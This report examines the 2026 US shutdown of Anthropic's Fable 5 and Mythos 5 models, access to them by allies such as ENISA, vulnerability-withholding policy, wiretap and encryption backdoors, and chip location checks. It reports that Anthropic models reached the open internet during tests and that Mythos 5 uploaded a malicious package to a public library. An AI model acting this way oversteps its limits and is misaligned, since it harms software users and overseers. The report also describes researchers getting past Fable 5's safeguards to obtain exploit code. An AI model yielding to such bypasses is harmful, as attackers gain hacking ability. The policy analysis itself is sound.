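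The shutdown probably did little immediate harm to public services. The models were three days old, so few organisations are likely to have depended on them, and older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that software set to adopt the newest model automatically could still have stopped. A hospital that had used Fable 5 for a year would have been harmed much more, with nobody at work on a Friday evening to test a replacement.

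What happened inside the US government is less clear. Semafor reports that government agencies were among the institutions that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, so some had presumably gone two weeks without it. Neither Semafor nor Axios names CISA or the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the government's electronic spying and protects its secret networks. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had given both agencies and the Treasury 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. If they lost the models for part of that time, the shutdown hindered the government's own work. At least one agency, CAISI, could still examine Fable 5, because it tested the model's old and new safeguards.

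### The dispute over the order

The government became concerned after Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration told Axios that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. According to Semafor, officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

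The worry about China explains the order's design better than the jailbreak does. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, so barring foreigners doesn't fix it, and Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards to bypass. But controlling who may use the model makes some sense if the fear was that a foreign intelligence service would reach it through a friendly company. The government may also have known things about the partner that Anthropic couldn't have learned.

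Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic distinguished this narrow bypass from a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said nobody had found one for Fable 5 in thousands of hours of testing by its own staff and others, including the US and British governments.

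Anthropic is a party to the dispute and ran these comparisons itself. It had also recently filed to go public, with a valuation above $900 billion, so it had a lot to lose if customers thought its newest product was unsafe or unreliable.

Anthropic's earlier statements also give the government's caution some support. On 2 June the company wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Mythos, and a week later it released Fable 5. It may have finished the safeguards that week, since it says it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, but an official who read both announcements had good reason to ask what had changed.

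Security professionals objected to the order almost immediately. In an open letter dated 14 June, they asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risks. More than 120 people had signed by the time PYMNTS published *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The German Marshall Fund describes the signatories as senior American and allied experts, and reports that leading critics thought the order had pushed allies away and weakened their common defence. Professionals who use these tools have an interest in keeping them, but they are also best placed to know what defenders had lost.

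The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies several departures from earlier practice:

- The Commerce Department had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model as such.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had taken the view that remote use of software generally isn't one, and Congress was considering a bill to give it that power.
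- It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner in the world.

The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress also questioned the order on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

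Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted a law that set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. An unpublished letter that gave no reasons did not meet that standard, whatever the merits of the decision. A hospital or foreign ministry that lost the service could not tell how long the interruption would last or whether it would happen again.

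### How the two sides settled it

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes these to the older Opus 4.8. A technician fixing a clinic's software may therefore get help from a weaker model if a request resembles an attack. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

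Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal rates each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument in June, although someone independent would still have to do the scoring.

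### ENISA's three-month wait

European governments had been asking for access to Mythos since the spring. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. The Next Web reported that finance ministers and the European Central Bank made similar demands because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and public services used, but no European institution could see the results.

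Anthropic invited ENISA to use Mythos after a meeting with the European Commission on 29 May. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that ENISA had no active access when the offer became public, because the EU first had to arrange secure conditions for using the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* also describes continuing talks over terms. The order of 12 June therefore blocked access that had not yet begun, although The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes ENISA as cut off.

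The Commission then had to raise the matter with the White House as well as with Anthropic. A meeting between ENISA and the company, planned before the order, was due to go ahead on 18 June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

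That announcement came 104 days after the meeting on 29 May, and the export control was in force for only 18 of those days. Most of the delay must have had other causes, such as the negotiations over secure access. But the US government may also have contributed to the delay after the control ended, since Anthropic was still coordinating with it about foreign partners.

OpenAI moved much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA already had an earlier OpenAI model for security work, so the two may already have settled some practical questions. The Commission's new powers may also have helped. Since 2 August it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and it had said it would seek access if necessary.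 The Commission hasn't said whether this influenced either company.

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, reportedly didn't get 5.1 either. ENISA's access doesn't extend to the companies that supply hospital software, so the benefit to a European hospital depends on whether ENISA can turn its tests into warnings and fixes.

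Some Europeans thought the delay mattered less than politicians suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, argued that companies were already fixing flaws with less advanced models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Foo, reporting for Reuters in early June, wrote that the first fears about Mythos seemed overstated. The queue of unpatched flaws also supports de Vries's argument, since Europe could have fixed many known problems without finding new ones.

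### What can restricting one company achieve?

If only one company can build a dangerous tool, limiting who can use it can keep it from attackers as long as nobody steals or copies it. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By September, OpenAI was already warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities and claiming that the model had overtaken Anthropic's.

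An American order also can't withdraw Chinese models from use. The German Marshall Fund reports that the best of them could do most of what Fable 5 did but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The June shutdown would hardly have affected an intelligence service that works with Chinese models, but a Belgian company that maintains hospital software could have lost its best tool for checking its own code if it had been using Fable 5.

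Some restriction is still useful. Many models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws don't show what Mythos 5 can do without safeguards. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, was the first model to complete both of the British institute's simulated multistage attacks. Keeping abilities like that from criminals for even six months helps if defenders use the time to patch their most widely used software.

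The models can also cause trouble without a malicious user. In September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software. The Next Web noted that ENISA received the model the same week. This is a reason to check how carefully a partner will run the model, whatever its nationality and however good its intentions.

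The case for limiting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations is therefore fairly strong while the model is more capable than what attackers have. Shutting down Fable 5 was harder to justify, unless the government had evidence of a much more serious jailbreak than the one Anthropic described. Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness, because it would bar a Canadian nurse and a Polish power engineer but admit an American fraudster. Checking organisations individually is better, but the dispute over the South Korean company shows that a supplier and its government can disagree about who passes.

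The order probably did only modest immediate harm to defenders' search for flaws, because Glasswing partners already had more findings than they could fix. It may have done more harm to defenders who used the models to write patches or watch for live attacks. One partner bank, for example, had used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The greater harm was in showing allies that they could lose a defensive tool overnight, without warning or explanation. A country that expects this may choose a worse tool that it controls.

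### What Washington and Brussels have planned

President Trump issued his executive order on AI and security on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, and it relies on cooperation. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA will use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had until 1 August to design a voluntary system for developers to work with the government before release, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a launch.

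Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the executive order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models. The Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement anyway, under different laws. Developers may now find it hard to see the voluntary system as entirely voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

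The same executive order is meant to give state and local authorities access to defensive AI tools. Access could help the town utilities and public hospitals that Glasswing's threshold leaves out, if it comes with people who can act on what the tools find.

The European Commission presented its own *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July. The American controls had made it more urgent, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*. The plan aims to assess advanced models before they reach the market, build experience in using them for defence, and draw up a "blueprint" for access to them. The Commission and ENISA are working with the EU's Joint Research Centre on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

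The plan sets out how the Commission will apply existing laws, including the AI Act and NIS2. It creates no new legal duties, as Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* notes. A testing platform might have removed one cause of ENISA's delay, since a company could hand over a model without first negotiating how to keep it secure. It would not stop an American export order. To protect itself against one, Europe would need either a strong model of its own or a firm agreement with Washington. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes before they interrupt access.

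### Countries outside the alliances

The EU could at least get a meeting at the White House, but many countries have no such influence, no comparable domestic model and few organisations large enough to interest Glasswing. India did better than most. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a few Indian organisations, whose names are not public, received Mythos Preview in June.

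Other countries still benefit indirectly when someone fixes software that they use. Anthropic's public list of flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to collect health data. Once the maintainers fix such a flaw, a clinic in Malawi can use the patch as freely as one in Norway, if it has someone to install it. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine software that a single small country wrote to administer its own welfare benefits.

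These countries also have the least protection against a cut-off. The French AI and Digital Council's note *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes the June shutdown as a "kill switch" made real, and cites Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. The council considers a large or lasting suspension of ordinary services unlikely, but believes the risk justifies reducing dependence now. For a poor country, the practical alternative may be a Chinese open-weight model, which no American order can switch off but has the weaknesses common to open models.

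### Who has access in December 2026

Anthropic's current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November and share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to general customers and has safeguards for hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 doesn't have those safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page in the software directory TrustList, lists three routes to access: a verification programme for security work, another for the life sciences, and a security product for large business customers. An organisation that wants Mythos 5.2 for general office work can't get it.

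Both versions cost $8 per million *tokens* (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output, so price doesn't determine who uses which. A clinic with one technician could perhaps afford to scan its software with Mythos 5.2, but it would need to pass the company's checks and understand the results. The clinic would usually do better to ask its software suppliers whether they use such a model and how quickly they release patches.

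The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended in June, but that did not settle whether the Commerce Department can impose them again. When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5's partial return, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". A foreign hospital or utility that relies on an American model for defence should therefore know which protections it would lose if it were cut off, and keep backups, network barriers and manual procedures that work without the model.

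## When do governments keep or create weaknesses that leave users exposed?

The US executive order of June 2026 promised rural hospitals and local utilities better defensive tools, but it left American agencies free to keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Many governments also require telecoms companies to build wiretap access into their networks, and some US lawmakers want AI chips to report their location. All three help a state watch or restrain dangerous people, but they can also give an intruder a way to harm people the state was not targeting.

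### Keeping flaws for intelligence use

An agency that knows of a zero-day can use it to read a hostile general's email or follow a ransomware gang. If it tells the software's maker, the maker writes a patch and the target may install it. The White House defended some secrecy in 2017, saying the country needed to act against extremely capable adversaries who might otherwise go undiscovered. But a hospital that uses the same software also stays exposed, and nobody there knows to take precautions.

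The United States decides case by case, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It works as follows:

1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
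2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work.
3. Specialists from the affected agencies have seven business days to agree on a recommendation.
4. A review board from ten departments and agencies decides, by a vote if necessary. An agency that disagrees can take the case to the National Security Council.
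5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year.

The board weighs a flaw's intelligence value against how widely people use the product, how easily others could find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. Besides disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret, the board can choose something in between, such as publishing a workaround without the details. Its members include the Treasury and the energy department but not the health department, which can take part only if it shows that a case concerns it. Agreements with foreign partners can also restrict what the government discloses.

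Outsiders can't judge how well this works. According to an official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which the board had considered in earlier years. The report didn't include how many flaws the government was still keeping.

The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years when a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread, disrupting about a third of England's NHS trusts and forcing them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a patch in March that could have protected most of the trusts' computers, but they had only two months to install it. The NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier.

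### China's two-day rule

A Chinese rule requires companies to report security flaws to the state. Its official aim is to get products patched promptly and help users take precautions, according to Mok (2021) in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The rule took effect on 1 September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists it as still in force.

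Article 7 of China's vulnerability disclosure rules requires a product's maker to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The rules only encourage researchers to report to the ministry, but forbid them to send unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. Lawfare's description of a podcast on the subject puts the two-day duty on researchers instead of makers.

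The ministry can use the reports to warn Chinese hospitals and power companies. It shares supervision with the internet regulator and the police ministry, according to Duan and Xie, two lawyers who analysed the rule when it came out. According to Lawfare's description of its podcast on the subject, the rule effectively helps the state stockpile flaws for attacks. The podcast's guests, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, had traced how reports could reach a body run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This shows that Chinese spies have an opportunity to use the reports, though it is harder to prove that a particular attack began with one.

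The American system probably keeps fewer flaws for longer, while the Chinese one could give the state a steady supply of flaws that it can use only briefly. When the American board keeps a flaw, the software's maker may not learn of it for years. In China the maker already knows and can start work on a patch, so the state's advantage usually lasts only until users install it. If a company reports a flaw on day 2, releases a patch on day 60 and a hospital installs it on day 90, Chinese intelligence could have up to 88 days to use the flaw there. Foreign companies that sell in China appear to have the same reporting duty, so some of the reports may concern software in European hospitals.

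From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is also due to make manufacturers give public authorities a first warning of flaws within 24 hours, but only of flaws that someone is already exploiting. This limit gives a government much less material for new attacks.

### When does withholding pay?

Suppose that keeping a flaw secret produces intelligence worth *V*. There is a chance *p* that someone else exploits the flaw, which would cost each of *n* exposed systems a loss of *L*. Withholding then pays only if

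*V* > *p* × *n* × *L*.

As an invented example, let *V* be $50 million, *n* 10,000 systems and *L* $100,000. An attack on all the systems would cost $1 billion, so the expected loss equals the value of the intelligence when *p* = 50 million ÷ 1 billion = 5%. If *p* is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million and the agency keeps the flaw secret. If AI raises *p* to 20%, the expected loss is $200 million and the agency should disclose the flaw, even though the intelligence is still worth $50 million.

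Before capable AI, some evidence supported a low *p*. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits in 2017 and found a 5.7% chance that someone else would discover a given flaw within a year. The chance within 90 days was below 1%, and the average exploit lasted 6.9 years. The article cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used a larger set of publicly reported flaws and estimated rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year.

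Finding a flaw isn't the same as exploiting it. If one finder in three attacks and the others report the flaw, RAND's figure gives *p* = 5.7% ÷ 3 = 1.9% for one year. But an agency may plan to use the flaw for five. The chance that someone else finds it in that time is

1 − 0.943^5 ≈ 25%,

which makes *p* about 8.5%. An agency that sets five years of intelligence against one year of risk will therefore keep too many flaws. The researchers themselves warned that the choice of period can greatly change the result, in slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2017 conference session.

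The formula also leaves out the danger that remains after disclosure. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and some users never install it. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 systems stay unpatched and attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting them. Disclosure then has an expected cost of $30 million, and the tipping point rises from 5% to (50 + 30) ÷ 1,000 = 8%. Slow patching gives agencies a slightly better argument for secrecy, but helping hospitals patch faster would also protect them from many other flaws.

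AI can also reduce *V*. If a defender finds the flaw and reports it after a few months, the agency loses the intelligence it expected from later years. The choice of whose losses to count may matter even more:

| Case | Expected loss that the state counts | Intelligence value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is 2%; the state counts all 10,000 systems | $20 million | $50 million | Withhold |
| *p* is 20%; the state counts all 10,000 systems | $200 million | $50 million | Disclose |
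| *p* is 20%; the state counts only the 2,000 systems at home | $40 million | $50 million | Withhold |
| The same, but defenders will soon find the flaw | $40 million | $10 million | Disclose |

In the third case, the state's choice is rational if it counts only its own gains and losses, but people abroad bear $160 million of the $200 million expected loss. Under the American charter, officials are supposed to consider the effect on relations with other countries, but they can do that without counting a Belgian patient's loss in full.

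Some harms are hard to include in the sum, such as a cancelled operation or the extra damage when many hospitals fail together. If someone steals an agency's tools, as happened with EternalBlue, the agency loses many secrets at once, so deciding about each flaw separately understates the danger. The agencies that want to use a flaw are best placed to estimate *V*, but they also have a reason to overestimate it.

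### Has AI made rediscovery more likely?

Intelligence agencies have long tried to keep flaws that "nobody but us" could find or use. It is harder to judge which flaws meet that test when anyone can download a capable AI model. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by August 2026 a researcher had used one such model, Kimi K3, to find new flaws in real software. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

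In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models find the same flaws. They gave seven models parts of Windows without source code or any hint of where to look. The models made 110 findings of previously unknown flaws, but these covered only 70 distinct flaws because some models found the same ones. At least 30 of the 70 must each have been found by only one model. For 77 of the 110 findings, another model had examined the same code without ever reporting a flaw there.

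Across all their experiments, Kim and colleagues also counted 146 flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the models had studied. A crash is only the first step towards a working attack, but the AI used for the whole search cost $53,500, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could rediscover 95 flaws that AI had already found in open-source software. The best model found 65 of them, or 68%, in four attempts. This overstates how likely the models are to find a flaw unaided, because the researchers told them which files to examine. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, which is common in websites, but only 31% of those in C, the language of much basic internet software. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, so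 they benefit if readers think such tools work well.

Evidence also suggests that AI hasn't yet found many of the flaws that attackers use. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied companies in Project Glasswing and found that attackers weren't using the additional flaws these companies discovered with AI. The number of the companies' zero-days that attackers exploited didn't change. An agency could take this as a sign that its own stock of undisclosed flaws is still safe from discovery, although the programme only began in April 2026 and AI may be removing flaws that attackers would have used later.

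The chance of rediscovery has probably risen, but the tenfold rise in the worked example is a guess. The board could test each case by running several downloadable models on the affected program. If a cheap model finds the flaw, it is hard to argue that nobody else will, and the agency should usually disclose it. If all the models miss it, the board learns less, because the models in the Windows experiment missed flaws in code they had examined.

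### Who decides when AI sends the government a flaw?

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the American process must change to handle the coming surge of flaws discovered by AI. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli (2026) expects the scarce resource to shift from expensive zero-days, which few besides governments bought, to the people who review and release fixes. If he is right, agencies will have less to gain from keeping a flaw secret, and their help with patching will become more valuable to everyone else.

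The main official change in 2026 was a new way for the government to learn about flaws. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. The Treasury must consult the NSA, among others, but the order doesn't mention the equities process.

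The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, started in July. It coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them, and the administration didn't explain at launch how it would protect the sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The omission is serious because a collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be even more useful to a thief than EternalBlue was.

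*When AI Finds a Software Flaw* (Schlangen, 2026) points out that the public documents also don't explain who may delay telling a software maker about a flaw. CISA kept its older reporting system open for traditional reports, so the same flaw could reach the government twice by different routes. Schlangen wants Congress to make Gold Eagle record where each confirmed, unpublished flaw came from and, by default, tell the maker immediately. An agency that wanted a delay would have to take the case to the equities process. This proposal seems sensible, because a company that reports a flaw to get it fixed has not agreed to supply a spying tool, and companies may stop reporting if they suspect their reports are being used that way.

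Other official guidance tends to favour fixing flaws. On 15 July, CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in publishing best practices for disclosing them, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

### Access built for wiretaps

Some governments require companies to build in access for interception. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to design their networks so that they can carry out court-approved wiretaps. The company runs a system that selects the suspect's calls and sends copies to investigators. Many other countries have similar laws.

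In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had reached these systems at American telecoms companies. The FBI and CISA confirmed the next month that intruders linked to the Chinese government had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. The intruders also took customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By December the White House had counted nine affected companies.

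Chinese intelligence could learn from a list of wiretap targets which of its spies the FBI had discovered, so access meant to protect the state may have harmed it too. Ordinary customers had their call records stolen and could do almost nothing to prevent it. A clinic can't avoid wiretap access by switching telephone companies, because every American telephone company has to support it.

In a joint advisory in August 2025, American and allied agencies found that the group mostly used known flaws in routers and other network equipment, so the wiretap systems don't seem to have been the way in. Better patching might have kept the intruders out, even with the wiretap systems in place. But once inside, they got information from those systems that a network without wiretaps wouldn't have held in one place.

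The danger was more direct in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders switched on wiretapping functions inside Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone hadn't bought the part of the product that manages wiretaps, so its staff had no normal way to see them.

Officials have disagreed about how to respond. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also obliges telephone companies to secure their networks. Under new leadership, the commission withdrew the ruling that November, which left customers relying more on the companies' promises. It called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and pointed to the companies' voluntary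 improvements.

### Apple's encrypted backups

Two months after CISA recommended end-to-end encryption, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data encrypted this way. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage. By default, Apple keeps keys to a customer's device backups, photos and notes, and can give investigators the contents in response to a valid legal demand. With the setting on, only the customer's devices have the keys, so Apple cannot provide a readable copy.

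Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with warrants. The government argues that police need this in terrorism and child abuse cases, and that they must still get a separate warrant to see anyone's data. The warrant requirement does protect users from police overreach, but it doesn't stop hackers. If Apple can unlock users' backups, anyone who takes over the right Apple system or bribes the right employee might be able to unlock them too.

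The dispute has gone through several stages:

- *February 2025.* Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, and said existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It said that it had never built a back door and never would.
- *April 2025.* The tribunal hearing Apple's challenge refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret.
- *August 2025.* Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which could have reached Americans' data.
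- *October 2025.* The Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, limited to British users.

British users still couldn't turn the setting on at the end of 2025. The law forbids companies to reveal such orders without permission, and the government doesn't normally comment on them, so the public may never hear officially whether the second order is still in force. The best public sign is whether Apple offers the setting in Britain again.

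The narrower order protects Americans but does not reduce the risk to British users. A doctor in Leeds who photographs a wound for a colleague may now have a copy of the photo in a backup that Apple can open. Some data, including saved passwords and records in Apple's Health app, remain end-to-end encrypted by default, so users have lost less protection than some headlines suggested.

Without built-in access, some investigations will fail, and police may rely more on breaking into suspects' phones, which often requires undisclosed flaws. Hacking one phone at a time limits how many people the police can watch, but every phone of the same model stays exposed while the flaw is secret. Hacking is still probably less dangerous than built-in access if the police use it rarely and the makers eventually learn of the flaws, because a universal way into backups would expose many more people at once.

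### Checking where AI chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them in another country and ship them on. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have location verification within 180 days of the act becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

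A check doesn't need satellite navigation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds puts the chip no more than

*d* = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 km

from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, however, because a busy network can delay an honest one. The check also fails if someone copies the key out of the chip.

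A chip can report its location without accepting commands that affect its work. To be shut down remotely, it must either accept an outside command to stop or stop automatically unless it regularly receives a new digital permit. A smuggler might use a stolen location key to fake a chip's location, but an attacker who stole a shutdown key could stop every data centre that uses the chips, including the one that runs the hospital's record summariser.

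The bill's first requirement covers only location. The bill would also have officials study further measures against unauthorised use and possibly require them later. Those measures could include some form of shutdown. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who supports the bill, has suggested preventing chips from starting up without a proper licence.

Chinese officials treat tracking and back doors in American chips as one threat. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking but published no technical evidence of a back door. The suspicion also served the Chinese government's interest in getting buyers to choose Chinese chips. Still, Chinese hospitals have reason to fear that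 the United States could switch off American chips remotely, just as European hospitals have reason to fear an American order to a cloud company.

Nvidia denies that its chips have back doors or kill switches, and opposes adding them. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s. The US government would have held spare keys to it, and a researcher found a serious weakness in it. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since buyers may avoid a chip that a foreign government can shut down, but the technical objection to kill switches is sound.

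Nvidia is more open to location checks. In December 2025 it said it had built optional software that monitors data centre owners' chips and can estimate where they are. It said the software could not control the chips. An honest owner might use it to find stolen equipment, but a smuggler can choose not to install it, so it does less for export control than a compulsory check would.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by the end of 2025. In early December 2026, Congress was considering adding stricter controls on AI chips to its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Stricter limits on sales wouldn't necessarily require chips to report their location, and a location requirement wouldn't need to include a way to shut them down.

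Location reports also create a risk, because a register of where the world's AI chips are would help a military planner choose targets, and Iran has already attacked data centres. The check could reduce this danger by recording only that a chip is in a permitted region, without a street address. If a chip fails the check, officials could ask the owner for an explanation and then inspect the site. Data centre staff would lose some time if the check was wrong, but an automatic shutdown could cut off a hospital because of a slow network connection.

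## What do users give up when AI services are guarded against foreign states?

Defences against foreign spies also affect people who have nothing to do with spying. A hospital's AI supplier may keep copies of the records its tool summarises so that it can look for attackers, and a nurse may lose access to the tool because of her nationality.

### Why providers keep conversations

A state's hackers can use the same AI services as everyone else, so providers scan requests for signs of misuse. Checking each request separately often isn't enough, because a large attack can consist of small tasks that look routine. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread across many sessions and accounts, so a provider has to store data for a while to see the pattern. Stored data also helps the provider notice when someone is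 using a business customer's stolen login.

This monitoring does find state activity. Anthropic detected a state campaign in September 2025, and OpenAI said the next month that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including both scams and state operations. Some of these disruptions protected ordinary people from a state. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for reporting protests in Western countries to Chinese authorities. But the number of networks disrupted doesn't show how many innocent people's conversations a company examined to find them.

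That number could be large because state attackers are so rare. As an invented example, suppose that a service has 10 million users, 100 of whom work for foreign intelligence services. A scanner catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so the share of flags that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Comparing requests over several weeks might reduce false alarms, which is a valid reason to retain the requests. Someone still has to review the remaining alarms, which are more likely to involve a security researcher or a journalist writing about hacking than a person who asks for recipes.

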